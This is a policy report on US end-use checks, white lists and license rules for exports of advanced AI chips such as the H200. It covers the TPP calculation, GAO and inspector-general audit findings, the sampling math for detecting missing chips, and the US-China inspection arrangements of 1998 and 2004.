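# End-Use Checks and Trusted-Buyer "White Lists" for Exports of Controlled Chips

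## What a conditional chip export has to prove

Governments use end-use checks and white lists to try to control what happens to sensitive products after allowing their export. In an end-use check, officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or that the goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. A white list names buyers, sites or companies that the government has approved in advance to receive goods on easier terms than others. Both now matter a good deal for the advanced chips that train and run AI systems. The United States forbids some sales of these chips and allows others only if the chips go to a named buyer for a permitted use.

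### Why the United States restricts advanced chips

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses and polices exports of goods with civil and military uses, imposed controls on advanced chips, computers that contain them and the equipment that makes them. China was the main target. When BIS revised the rules a year later, it said that such chips help a country build weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models trained on them can improve the design and use of all three (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

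The controls have since expanded "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Between those two dates, BIS eased its policy on some sales to China. The rule that ended the Diffusion Rule also added new restrictions elsewhere.

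Some of this wavering follows from BIS's mission. The mission statement printed under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) combines national security and foreign policy with economic objectives and American technological leadership. BIS is supposed to keep chips from some buyers while helping American firms stay ahead, which usually means selling. It also leaves much of the daily work to the sellers. A majority staff report from the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), found that BIS did not require chip companies' compliance programs to contain any specific component or undergo outside review.

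### How BIS decides a license application

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip from the United States applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a license. Under the bureau's application rules, *Part 748*, the applicant is normally the exporter, meaning the party in the United States with the authority to send the goods abroad. The applicant must disclose the names and addresses of everyone involved in the transaction, and a license obtained without the required disclosures is void. BIS keeps applications confidential unless senior Commerce officials approve their release, so outsiders seldom learn what a particular buyer promised. The licensing arrangement is awkward because the exporter answers to the US government for chips that another company will hold.

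BIS and other reviewing agencies then judge the application under one of three review policies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, and under a presumption of approval, they approve unless they find a strong reason to refuse. Case-by-case review has no default, so the reviewers weigh the buyer, the product and the stated use. The 2023 rules set a presumption of denial for Macau and for "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. They set a presumption of approval for the other destinations that needed a license, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or an embargoed country. Guidance of May 31, 2026 from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that the license requirement depends on headquarters as well as destination, so it also covers a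 Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to buyers in China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. That policy gives officials wide discretion. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Chips can also be licensed without being delivered. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that House records of these approvals are marked "Approved, not shipped."

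Alongside these country policies, BIS keeps lists of particular companies. The best known is the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign parties. Exporters need a license to ship to them, and BIS usually refuses it. BIS added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei in 2019. The validated end-user program is a white list. It lets exporters ship stated items to approved sites under one general authorization instead of many separate licenses, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS sometimes changes both lists at once. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) describes a December 2024 rule that added 140 parties to the Entity List and removed three from the white list.

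Blacklists and white lists differ in how they treat a company that appears on neither. A blacklist leaves it under the ordinary rules, so the government has to find and name each offender, and an offender can try to trade under a new name. BIS tried to narrow that gap in September 2025 by extending its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the change until November 9, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* notes a further extension. Under a white list, an unknown company gets no benefit until it has shown that it deserves one. The risk is that a company earns its place and then behaves differently.

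### Measuring a chip

Whether a chip needs a license at all depends largely on its total processing performance (TPP), a measure of raw computing power. The 2023 rules define it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count this as two operations, so the datasheet figure can be used directly for "2 × MacTOPS". The bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

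For the H200, NVIDIA gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. A footnote in an earlier datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) adds two words that change the answer: "With sparsity." The chip can skip some of the zeros in suitably prepared data, which doubles the headline speed, and the US rule counts only the speed without this shortcut. So both figures have to be halved first:

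- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 thus has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the main control threshold of 4,800. (A second test covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and high enough performance per square millimeter of silicon.) The January 2026 policy for China covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, and the H200 is well under that limit. Without the halving, its TPP would be calculated as 31,664, which is over the limit.

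TPP is convenient for regulators because a laboratory can check it before the chip leaves the country. But it describes only the chip, and an H200 has the same TPP in a hospital as in a weapons laboratory. To tell the two cases apart, regulators need evidence of who is using the chip and where.

### One sale, followed to the data center

Suppose an American manufacturer sells 100 servers, each with eight H200s, for a data center in Malaysia. Such a sale has needed a license since November 2026, unless the buyer has an American parent company. BIS requires the license because it counts Malaysia among five countries with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Diversion means moving an exported item to a person, place or use that its license does not allow.

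Suppose a trading company in Singapore signs a contract for servers, a freight forwarder takes the crates through its warehouse, and a data center operator receives and installs the servers and rents computing time to customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the trading company the purchaser, the forwarder the intermediate consignee and the operator the ultimate consignee. It defines the end user as whoever abroad "receives and ultimately uses" the goods. That definition suits a machine tool better than a server, because a customer who rents the chips over a network uses them without receiving them. Here "end user" covers both whoever holds the chips and whoever uses them.

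The end use is what the end user does with the goods. The export-control glossary of UALR, the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, defines it as a description of how the consignee *intends* to use them, and at the time of the application an intention is all that anyone can offer. Suppose BIS accepts it and grants the license. Four things then have to be true for the conditions to hold, and they give the questions against which one can judge any method of checking:

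1. Did the named buyer receive the chips?
2. Are they still there?
3. Who is using them?
4. For what?

Receipt is a single event with a date, a place and paperwork. An official can visit the data center and compare the serial numbers on the servers with those on the export documents. The trading company may still plan to supply another customer, the forwarder may send the crates elsewhere, or the operator may be a shell set up for this one purchase. The license requirement depends on the ultimate parent, so somebody also has to find out who owns the company that signed. But these are facts about the past, so they will not change after an official has established them.

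Exported chips have to be checked repeatedly, because a count of 800 chips in March doesn't show whether they are still there in April. Servers are portable and can be resold, and counting the boxes does not reveal whether someone has removed the chips. License requirements continue to apply after export, so sending the chips to a third country, or transferring them to someone else in Malaysia, can require a new license. But the person who needs that license may never have dealt with BIS and may not want to. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips with the Chinese company Megaspeed. Some of those chips may have ended up in China, but this is uncertain even for deals of that size.

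The chips can also stay where they should be and still serve, through remote access, someone the license was meant to exclude. A site visit does little to solve this problem, because the racks look the same whoever has rented them. The evidence is in contracts, payments and account records, which are kept by an operator whose revenue comes from the customers it is supposed to screen. Those customers may in turn resell their computing time or hide their owners. The control in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) therefore covers indirect as well as direct access by companies with headquarters in China and other embargoed countries. It applies above a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 758 H200s. The operator of the imagined data center would cross that line when it rented such companies the 95th of its 100 servers, and an inspector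 who found all 100 in place could not tell whether it had.

Purpose is harder still to prove, because even a correctly identified customer can use the same chips for more than one thing. An internet company might use its servers to recommend videos during the day and to train a model for the army at night. The November 2026 rule requires no license for "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, so a server's legal status can depend on the program it is running. Outsiders could verify this only by looking into the customer's computations, which contain its trade secrets and other people's data. Even that might not be enough, because a company can train a model for civil purposes and later pass a copy to a military user, without the chips having done anything their license forbade.

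The order is not strict. A large cloud provider with good billing records may know its customers better than anyone knows where a crate in transit is. In general, though, each step down the list moves from facts an outsider can see and count to facts only the parties know, and the answers go out of date faster. A good answer to one question also does not settle the next. Proof that the chips are in the right building does not show who has logged in to them, and if the chips have left the building, the later questions cannot be answered at all.

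### The case for and against selling on conditions

The most concrete argument for allowing sales is that they bring in money for the US government and the manufacturers. When President Trump announced in December 2025 that the H200 and a comparable AMD chip could be sold to China, the government was to receive a 25% fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Many buyers also want the chips for ordinary business. BIS acknowledges this in its exemption for recommender systems, which it thinks do not pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

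The third argument is that buyers who build their businesses on American chips remain customers with something to lose, while those who cannot get the chips will fund the development of a rival. In the comments on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American ones. BIS answered that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep its controls as focused as possible. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because a government that fears being cut off may buy American chips and finance a rival anyway.

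Opponents point out that the same chip can serve civil and military work. The uses that BIS feared in November 2026 included cyber-espionage, disinformation and better weapons of mass destruction, none of which needs a special military chip. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, concluded in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy."

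Their other argument is that a sale is hard to reverse. BIS can revoke a license, remove a company from a white list or put it on the Entity List, but these measures only stop future shipments. They don't recover chips already delivered or models already trained on them. BIS made a similar argument for the speed of the 2022 rules, writing that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile parts for future supercomputers. Refusing a sale leaves the government free to approve it next year, but it also means lost sales and perhaps a stronger competitor, and smugglers can get around it. The Senate subcommittee's staff described China's smuggling networks as vast and "barely disguised".

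Better verification would settle only part of this dispute. Reliable answers to the four questions would largely address the worry that a civilian data center's chips will end up with the army. Anyone who thinks a stronger Chinese AI industry is itself the danger would still object, because even a sale that met every condition would strengthen that industry.

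## How end-use checks work and how many are needed

For most controlled goods, the US government's main evidence of what happened after delivery is an end-use check. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of them in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. All but 54 were post-shipment verifications, which take place after the goods arrive. The other 54 were pre-license checks, which take place while BIS is deciding whether to grant a license. BIS handled about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, or roughly 560 for every pre-license check.

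### Before the license

Enforcement staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) screen every license application electronically and review some individually for the risk of diversion. If they or another agency have doubts about the buyer and want more evidence, they can request a pre-license check, which is a visit to find out whether the deal is genuine and the buyer suitable. According to an archived BIS web page, the result goes into the recommendation that the enforcement staff make to the licensing offices. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the agencies may still approve the sale with conditions if doubts remain.

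At the imagined data center in Malaysia, the visitor would want to see a building with enough power and cooling for 100 servers, and an operator with staff and customers. An empty hall without electricity would be a good reason to refuse. But the chips would not have arrived yet, so the visitor could not count them, and a real data center may never receive the servers someone ordered in its name.

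### After delivery

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how BIS staff carry out a post-shipment verification. Specialists first look for suspicious shipments by searching shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. BIS gives them a list of priorities each year. They propose a check and, once it is approved, notify the company, the foreign government or both. US embassies help arrange the visit, so the host normally knows that an officer is coming.

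Export control officers, who are BIS officials posted at American embassies and consulates, usually make the visits. They made about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025. BIS sends pairs of special agents from the United States to countries outside the officers' areas. It also uses staff of the International Trade Administration, whose ordinary job is to promote American exports. In a 2025 study on firearms, GAO found that neither agency had guidance on keeping the checks separate from export promotion, and that BIS could not be sure these staff were qualified or impartial.

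Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the license and its conditions, the shipping papers, the invoice and a description of the goods from the exporter, so that the officer can compare them with what is on the site. Under Commerce's guidelines, as GAO reported them, the officer must visit the company, and the most important task is to physically inspect the goods or the records showing what became of them. The officer has to establish whether the goods are there, whether the company can account for the whole shipment and whether it is using the goods as the license states. The guidelines also cover signs of impropriety and evasive answers, which are largely matters of judgment.

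Afterwards the officer recommends one of three ratings, and a supervisor at BIS makes the final decision:

- *Favorable*: the company is using the item in full compliance with the license and the export rules.
- *Unfavorable*: there are signs of a violation, such as diversion or unauthorized use.
- *Unverified*: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry, had disappeared or could not say where the goods were.

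BIS takes no further action after a favorable rating. After an unfavorable or "unverified" rating, the specialist is supposed to put the company on an internal Watch List so that BIS examines its later license applications more closely. An unfavorable rating should also lead to a preliminary investigation. If the rating is "unverified", the specialist can nominate the company for the public Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose good faith BIS could not confirm. Exporters may still send goods that need no license to a listed party, but they must first get a written statement from that party, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*.

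Sometimes the host government prevents the visit. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS adds a company to the Unverified List if its government has held up a check for 60 days. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022). The accompanying rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022) makes a government's sustained lack of cooperation a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. Because the company is penalized for its government's conduct, it has a reason to press its own officials to let the check go ahead.

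### What lay behind the favorable ratings

For its 2004 study, GAO examined the reports on 428 post-shipment verifications from fiscal 2000 to 2002 and surveyed all 35 special agents who had taken part in checks during those years, 26 of whom replied. Its staff also visited or spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia, and watched an American team at work in Russia.

In those three years, Commerce approved 26,340 licenses for goods with both civil and military uses. Of these, 7,680 were for "countries of concern," GAO's label for 14 countries that appeared on at least five of 12 official US lists. GAO gives this share as 28 percent, but its counts work out to 29 percent. China accounted for 2,644 of the 7,680 licenses, more than any other country in the group. The 428 verifications equal about 6 percent of the 7,680, which slightly overstates the coverage because some verifications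 were for goods that didn't need a license.

Officials rated 82 percent of the checks favorable, but in 62 of those cases no agent had seen the item. Agents also did 104 checks at the importer's office instead of at the company using the goods, and still rated 57 of them favorable. In January 2003, agents visited a Russian company that had imported thermal imaging cameras, which can be used to inspect power lines or watch enemy troops. All but one of the cameras were out in the field for demonstrations. The agents accepted the company's account of how it was using them and gave a favorable rating.

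The agencies had attached conditions to 99 percent of the licenses for countries of concern, often to settle doubts that might otherwise have led to a refusal. Yet nine of the 25 companies told GAO that American officials had not asked about these conditions or tried to verify them. Only five had a copy. When asked for the license conditions, an Indian company produced its sales contract because it thought "conditions" meant the terms of the sale.

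Agents also had trouble judging what they saw. More than three quarters of those who replied had received no training in electronics, telecommunications, information security and several other technologies, which together accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern, though about two thirds found it easy to assess conditions on computers. For a check on chipmaking tools in China in February 2003, Commerce used engineers, who spent a day studying the equipment beforehand. This preparation took time, but it let them examine the condition itself, and they concluded that the company had complied.

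An unfavorable check had limited consequences. Worldwide, 81 unfavorable checks put 53 companies on the Watch List, and Commerce could not tell GAO whether any of them had later received licenses. A senior official described an unfavorable check as the opinion of two individuals, which carried less weight than a position agreed among agencies. Commerce disputed GAO's conclusion that verifications gave only limited assurance, saying GAO had assumed too large a role for them. GAO replied that Commerce had called them the first line of defense after export in its own guidance.

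Commerce nevertheless accepted GAO's three recommendations. It revised its manual for agents, its checklist and its training, and it required exporters to tell end users the license conditions in writing. Agents had to take the conditions with them, and a visit counted as successful only if they could check compliance. By June 2006, GAO considered all three recommendations carried out. The changes did not solve the problem of access, especially in China, which limited the number of checks each year and in 2004 reached an understanding with the United States about visits.

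### Twenty years later

The inspector general's May 2026 audit shows that the choice of checks still depends heavily on individual specialists. It covers fiscal 2022 and 2023, when BIS made 676 checks related mainly to Russia and Belarus. The auditors reviewed 157 of these, including every unfavorable or unverified one, and interviewed the eight specialists responsible for choosing them. One specialist searched the previous 12 months of shipments, while another went back as far as five years. Most did not know about or use the official priorities, and none had made a risk assessment.

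The specialists had left shipping records or evidence from the visit out of BIS's case system for 111 of the 157 checks. They later produced documents for 79 of those checks, but for seven they could not find even the trip report. After GAO's study, Commerce had told agents to verify license conditions, but without the evidence a supervisor has little way of knowing whether they did.

BIS defended the program by pointing out that almost 20 percent of these checks had not ended favorably. That figure is correct, but it combines 38 checks in which officers found signs of a violation, less than 6 percent of the total, with 94 that they could not complete. Specialists never put 15 of the parties from those 94 checks on the Watch List and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One listing took 706 days.

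A month later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reported that BIS had approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024, with a low of 62 in 2022 and a high of 238 in 2023. Ninety-nine were still open in the case system. BIS had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the remaining 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned this from the auditors. The system cannot send reminders, so staff have to check the records one by one.

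The 642 verifications amount to roughly one for every 14,600 exports, out of a total of about 9.3 million. BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit. The objection has some merit, since most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and goods such as soybeans don't need national security inspections. A better comparison would count only risky goods, but neither audit provides one. On China, BIS also argued that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement. The auditors replied that the checks are the main way it verifies that goods stay with the right user. Congress had taken an interest before either audit appeared. Akin's *Department Of Commerce Required To Annually Report Export Licensing Information To Congress* (2025) describes a new duty to report on end-use checks every year.

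### Officers and budget

In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations abroad. It made 2,988 checks worldwide in those two years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. The number of enforcement officials overseas has since grown to 25, and Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to pay for 65. The fiscal 2027 request would raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its positions from 299 to 669.

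The request for BIS as a whole is $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, 2026). That is $215 million above the 2026 level (Department of Commerce, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to support the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's spending bill would give BIS $414.2 million, somewhat less than requested, according to the committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. The bill was still a committee draft on November 12, 2026.

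This would be a sharp break with the past. BIS's funding roughly doubled from fiscal 2013 to 2024, while its positions rose from 403 to 585. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and instead worked out its staffing needs each year for the budget request.

Officers abroad carried out roughly 1,600 checks in fiscal 2025. If there were 25 officers, they averaged about 65 checks each, and at that rate 65 officers could make around 4,200. The estimate is crude because new postings take time to become productive and some are in places where visits are hard to arrange. The number of visits is also a poor measure of coverage, since a visit may concern anything from a single laboratory instrument to a data center with thousands of servers.

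### How many chips to inspect

The inspector general asked BIS to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that its priorities and access change and that an arbitrary target would push officers to hurry. But the number doesn't have to be arbitrary. For a stock of chips, it follows from how large a loss the government decides matters and how sure it wants to be of noticing a loss that large.

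Suppose a buyer's inventory lists N chips and D of them are missing. An inspector draws n serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. C(N, n) stands for the number of different samples of n chips that the inspector could draw from the list. C(N − D, n) is the number of samples that happen to contain only chips that are still there. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the inspector notices nothing, so the chance of finding at least one chip missing is

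P = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

If 750 of 75,000 chips (1 percent) are missing, each chip an inspector selects at random has about a 99 percent chance of being present. These chances multiply, so the chance that every selected chip is present is 37 percent after 100 selections and just below 5 percent after 298. About 300 selections therefore give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 75 chips (0.1 percent) are missing, the inspector needs about 2,900 selections for the same chance.

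The calculation also works for whole servers. With eight chips in each, the same stock fills 9,375 servers.

| What is missing | What the inspector draws | Draws for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 750 chips | Chips, from 75,000 | 298 |
| 75 chips | Chips, from 75,000 | 2,936 |
| 94 whole servers (752 chips) | Servers, from 9,375 | 293 |
| 9 whole servers (72 chips) | Servers, from 9,375 | 2,654 |
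| One chip from each of 750 servers | Servers, from 9,375, with every chip examined | 36 |

Sampling servers takes almost as many draws as sampling chips, but each server is much easier to find than a chip inside it. The exception is the last line, in which someone removes single chips from many servers. An inspector who only counts servers will miss this loss, but one who opens them will discover it more easily than any other, because taking 750 chips one at a time leaves 8 percent of the servers incomplete.

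The required sample depends mostly on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the size of the stock. Dividing three by that share gives roughly the number of checks needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. With 750,000 chips and 1 percent missing, the inspector would need to check 299, one more than before. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of calculation when they check declared stocks of material.

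So a small percentage is not in itself a sign of a weak program. The 298 chips are only 0.4 percent of the stock, less than the 1 percent that the inspector general considers too little to give assurance. But BIS does not have a random sample. Its specialists choose cases that look suspicious, which is a sensible way to catch offenders if their suspicions are good, but the results show little about buyers nobody suspected. Of the checks GAO studied, 82 percent were favorable, but this does not mean that 82 percent of all buyers were honest or that the other 18 percent were dishonest.

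Hundreds of chips could also be missing even if the inspector finds all 298 in the sample. The inspector can then reasonably conclude that less than 1 percent of the stock is missing, but 1 percent is 750 chips. If they are H200s, that is just under the 758 at which the United States now starts to control remote access by Chinese companies. Ruling out a loss of 0.1 percent, or 75 chips, would require a sample of 2,936. At five minutes a chip, one officer would need about 25 hours to check 298 chips and six working weeks to check 2,936.

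The officer can spread these checks over several visits. Three visits with 100 draws each are about as likely to reveal a lasting gap as one visit with 300, and they can also detect chips removed between visits. Because servers are easy to move, several visits are probably a better use of the officer's time.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes the inventory is complete. If a buyer has received 80,000 chips and lists 75,000, an inspector could examine every chip on the list without learning anything about the other 5,000. The list therefore has to come from someone other than the buyer, or at least agree with the records of the manufacturer and the exporter.

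Random draws are also of little use if the host decides where they take place. Suppose that the 75,000 chips are spread evenly over ten sites and all 750 missing chips belong to one of them. An inspector who visits three sites chosen at random has a 30 percent chance of including that site. A hundred draws there would almost certainly reveal the gap, since a tenth of the site's chips are gone, but more draws at each site visited cannot raise the overall chance of detection above 30 percent. If the host picks the three sites, the chance may be zero.

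Advance notice causes a similar problem. D in the formula is the number of chips missing on the day of the visit, and an operator with two weeks' warning may be able to get some of them back. Officials can't realistically visit a secure data center in another country unannounced, but they can withhold the serial numbers of the sampled chips until they arrive. This at least prevents the operator from preparing only those chips.

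The number of draws needed also depends on how well the inspector can recognize substitutes. If each missing chip has been replaced with something else and the inspector recognizes only half of the substitutes, the check needs about 600 draws instead of 298. If the inspector cannot recognize any of them, even a complete count will find nothing. The training gaps that GAO reported therefore make inspectors less able to detect missing chips. One remedy is to bring engineers, as Commerce did in 2003. Another is to have the chip prove its identity electronically, and perhaps its location too.

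An inspector can also make the opposite error of treating a missing serial number as proof of diversion. Chips fail, and operators send them back for repair or replacement. Among tens of thousands of chips, some will almost certainly be missing for this reason. Without good repair records, the operator can explain any missing chip this way, and the inspector cannot check whether the explanation is true.

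### A registry with random inspections

An inventory that the buyer does not control would remedy several of these problems. In 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) has the broader aim of verifying compliance with rules on training large AI models. It also relies on tracking who owns specialized chips and inspecting a random sample of them, because a developer could otherwise train a model on chips that nobody knew about.

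In a registry suited to export controls, the manufacturer could record each chip's serial number, server and first buyer when the chip leaves the factory. Each later owner would report a sale, a move to another site or a failure. An inspector would draw serial numbers from the registry, go to the recorded addresses and ask to see the chips. If a chip were missing, the last registered owner would have to explain why. BIS could also compare the registry with the shipping papers before an inspector travels. In GAO's study, one reason for an inconclusive check was that a serial number from the manufacturer did not match the item on the site. Better records could help resolve such discrepancies.

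The registry would also let BIS choose some buyers to inspect based on intelligence and others at random from everyone who holds controlled chips. BIS could use the random inspections to estimate how many chips are missing overall, which it cannot do with its present checks. Because of the random selection, even a company with a clean record could be inspected.

A chip registry would face considerable practical difficulties. It would miss chips sold before it began unless their owners came forward, and owners with something to hide would be the least likely to do so. Foreign owners may resent telling the US government where their computers are, and a central list of data centers and their equipment would attract spies and competitors. Someone would also have to update the list when chips were resold or repaired, or when their owners went bankrupt. Even a perfect registry would show only that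 chips had been received and where they were, not how they were being used.

### What the smuggling cases show

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the American company Super Micro to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. According to the indictment, the servers went through front companies in Southeast Asia. One of the accused, Yih-Shyan Liaw, was a co-founder, executive vice president and board member of Super Micro. The charges are accusations that a court may reject.

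Even as an allegation, the case shows a weakness in the procedure. A front company can have a real address, real staff and an invoice that matches the shipment, so a pre-license visitor may find nothing wrong. A visitor after delivery may arrive before the servers are moved elsewhere. The officer also checks the buyer's account against documents from the exporter, which are unreliable if someone senior there is helping the buyer.

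Some violations leave little for a visiting officer to inspect. The officer can count machines at a customer's site but can't count copies of a program in the same way. In 2025, for example, BIS fined the American company Cadence Design Systems $95 million for exports, including chip-design software, to Chinese companies on the Entity List.

It is unclear how often visits lead to prosecutions. Commerce officials told GAO for its 2004 study that none of their closed enforcement cases had begun with a post-shipment verification. They promised a new database that would trace leads to their source. More than two decades later, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that BIS still could not really measure how much end-use checks improve compliance. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal 2025, for offenses ranging from illegal exports to money laundering, but the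 annual report does not give the number that began with a visit.

Visits may deter some diversion, which these figures would not show. But investigators have better tools for building a criminal case in the United States, where BIS's special agents can issue subpoenas, seize goods and make arrests. GAO noted that the same agents cannot conduct investigations when they travel abroad for a verification. They can ask to see the servers and the records, but the company or its government can refuse.

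## Agreements that let inspectors in

American officers need the host country's permission to check goods abroad. Where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't count on getting permission for each visit, it tries to agree on terms with the host government in advance.

Suppose the 100 servers from the earlier example had gone to Shanghai instead of Malaysia. The two governments would first have to agree which goods American officers may check, for example everything shipped under a license or only goods whose buyer the Chinese government has vouched for. They would have to agree how much notice the officers must give and how long after delivery they may still visit. They would also have to decide who accompanies the officers, because employees are unlikely to contradict their company in front of their own government's officials. The agreement should also cover what the officers may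 see, which could range from the outside of the racks to the records of who has used the chips. Finally, it needs to include a consequence for refusing a check, because otherwise the host government can sign the agreement and then ignore it.

### China before 2004

American officials had been asking to check exported goods in China since the early 1980s. China usually refused, citing national sovereignty, and faced few consequences because the United States kept approving exports of powerful computers.

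A 1997 case shows how much the United States depended on the Chinese government for information. A Hong Kong reseller had sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese scientific institute, but the machine went to a different institute in Changsha. When the US embassy asked about that institute, China's trade ministry denied that it had military ties. The ministry later reported that the institute did not exist and that the real buyer was a company linked to the commission that ran China's defense industry. Sun recovered the computer that November, although the ministry had declined to help. The ministry could find out things that a visiting officer would not have learned by inspecting the machine, and it chose when to share them.

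In June 1998 China agreed to allow visits after delivery, on terms that left it in control of every step. By mid-November the Commerce Department had completed one check of a high-performance computer, and another was pending. It had not checked most of the others because those sales fell outside the arrangement. American officials hoped to bring more sales under the arrangement by having exporters obtain end-user certificates, in which the Chinese government vouches for the buyer. The Chinese office responsible for these certificates reportedly had a staff of five.

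Kenneth Juster, who headed BIS in the early 2000s, argued that this was not enough. FreightWaves' *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China* reported that he told exporters BIS needed routine checks in China if it was to base licensing decisions on whether a buyer was genuine.

### The terms of the April 2004 understanding

In April 2004, Juster and a Chinese vice minister of commerce exchanged letters that set out new rules for visits. The Commerce Department's *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), a fact sheet on that month's trade talks, lists three elements: procedures for the visits, a mechanism for consulting on any problems, and an expectation that American high-technology exports to China would grow as a result.

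The fact sheet does not give the procedures, but later accounts describe several of them. Commerce Department auditors joined a visit in 2005 and described it in a joint review by the Offices of Inspector General (2007) of six American agencies. In a 2023 report, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee criticized the agreement's limits. Two law firms summarized that report, in McClafferty and Mince's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach* (2023) and Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. The table compares the terms in these later accounts with those of 1998.

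| | June 1998 | April 2004, as later described |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Exports shipped after the agreement | Controlled goods with civil and military uses |
| Consent | China may refuse any request and decides the date | Agreed procedures, but each visit still needs Chinese consent |
| Who inspects | A Chinese ministry, with American embassy staff only if invited | An American officer, with Chinese commerce officials present |
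| Time limit | Six months after arrival | 180 days after shipment |

The main gain was that American officers could now inspect firms themselves, though Chinese officials still accompanied them. When the auditors visited a firm in Guangzhou with the American officer, officials from the Chinese commerce ministry came too. An escort can be useful, since a local manager who sees that the ministry approves of a visit may be more willing to open the records. But with officials present, the manager may also stick to the official version.

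The time limit hardly changed. BIS can check goods in other countries for up to five years after shipment, according to McClafferty and Mince. The Chinese limit is six months, which is only the first tenth of a server's working life if the server lasts five years. Any repeat visits to detect later removals would also have to take place within those six months.

The agreement also allowed the United States only one full-time export control officer in China, Baker McKenzie noted. That left little spare capacity, and for three months in fiscal 2005 an embassy official whose main job was trade promotion had to handle the visits.

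In July 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006) proposed that exporters obtain a Chinese end-user certificate for any licensed item worth more than $5,000. The existing requirement applied only to goods controlled for national security reasons. Computers that needed a license required a certificate whatever their value. The bureau expected the change to make visits easier to arrange, and it issued a final rule in June 2007.

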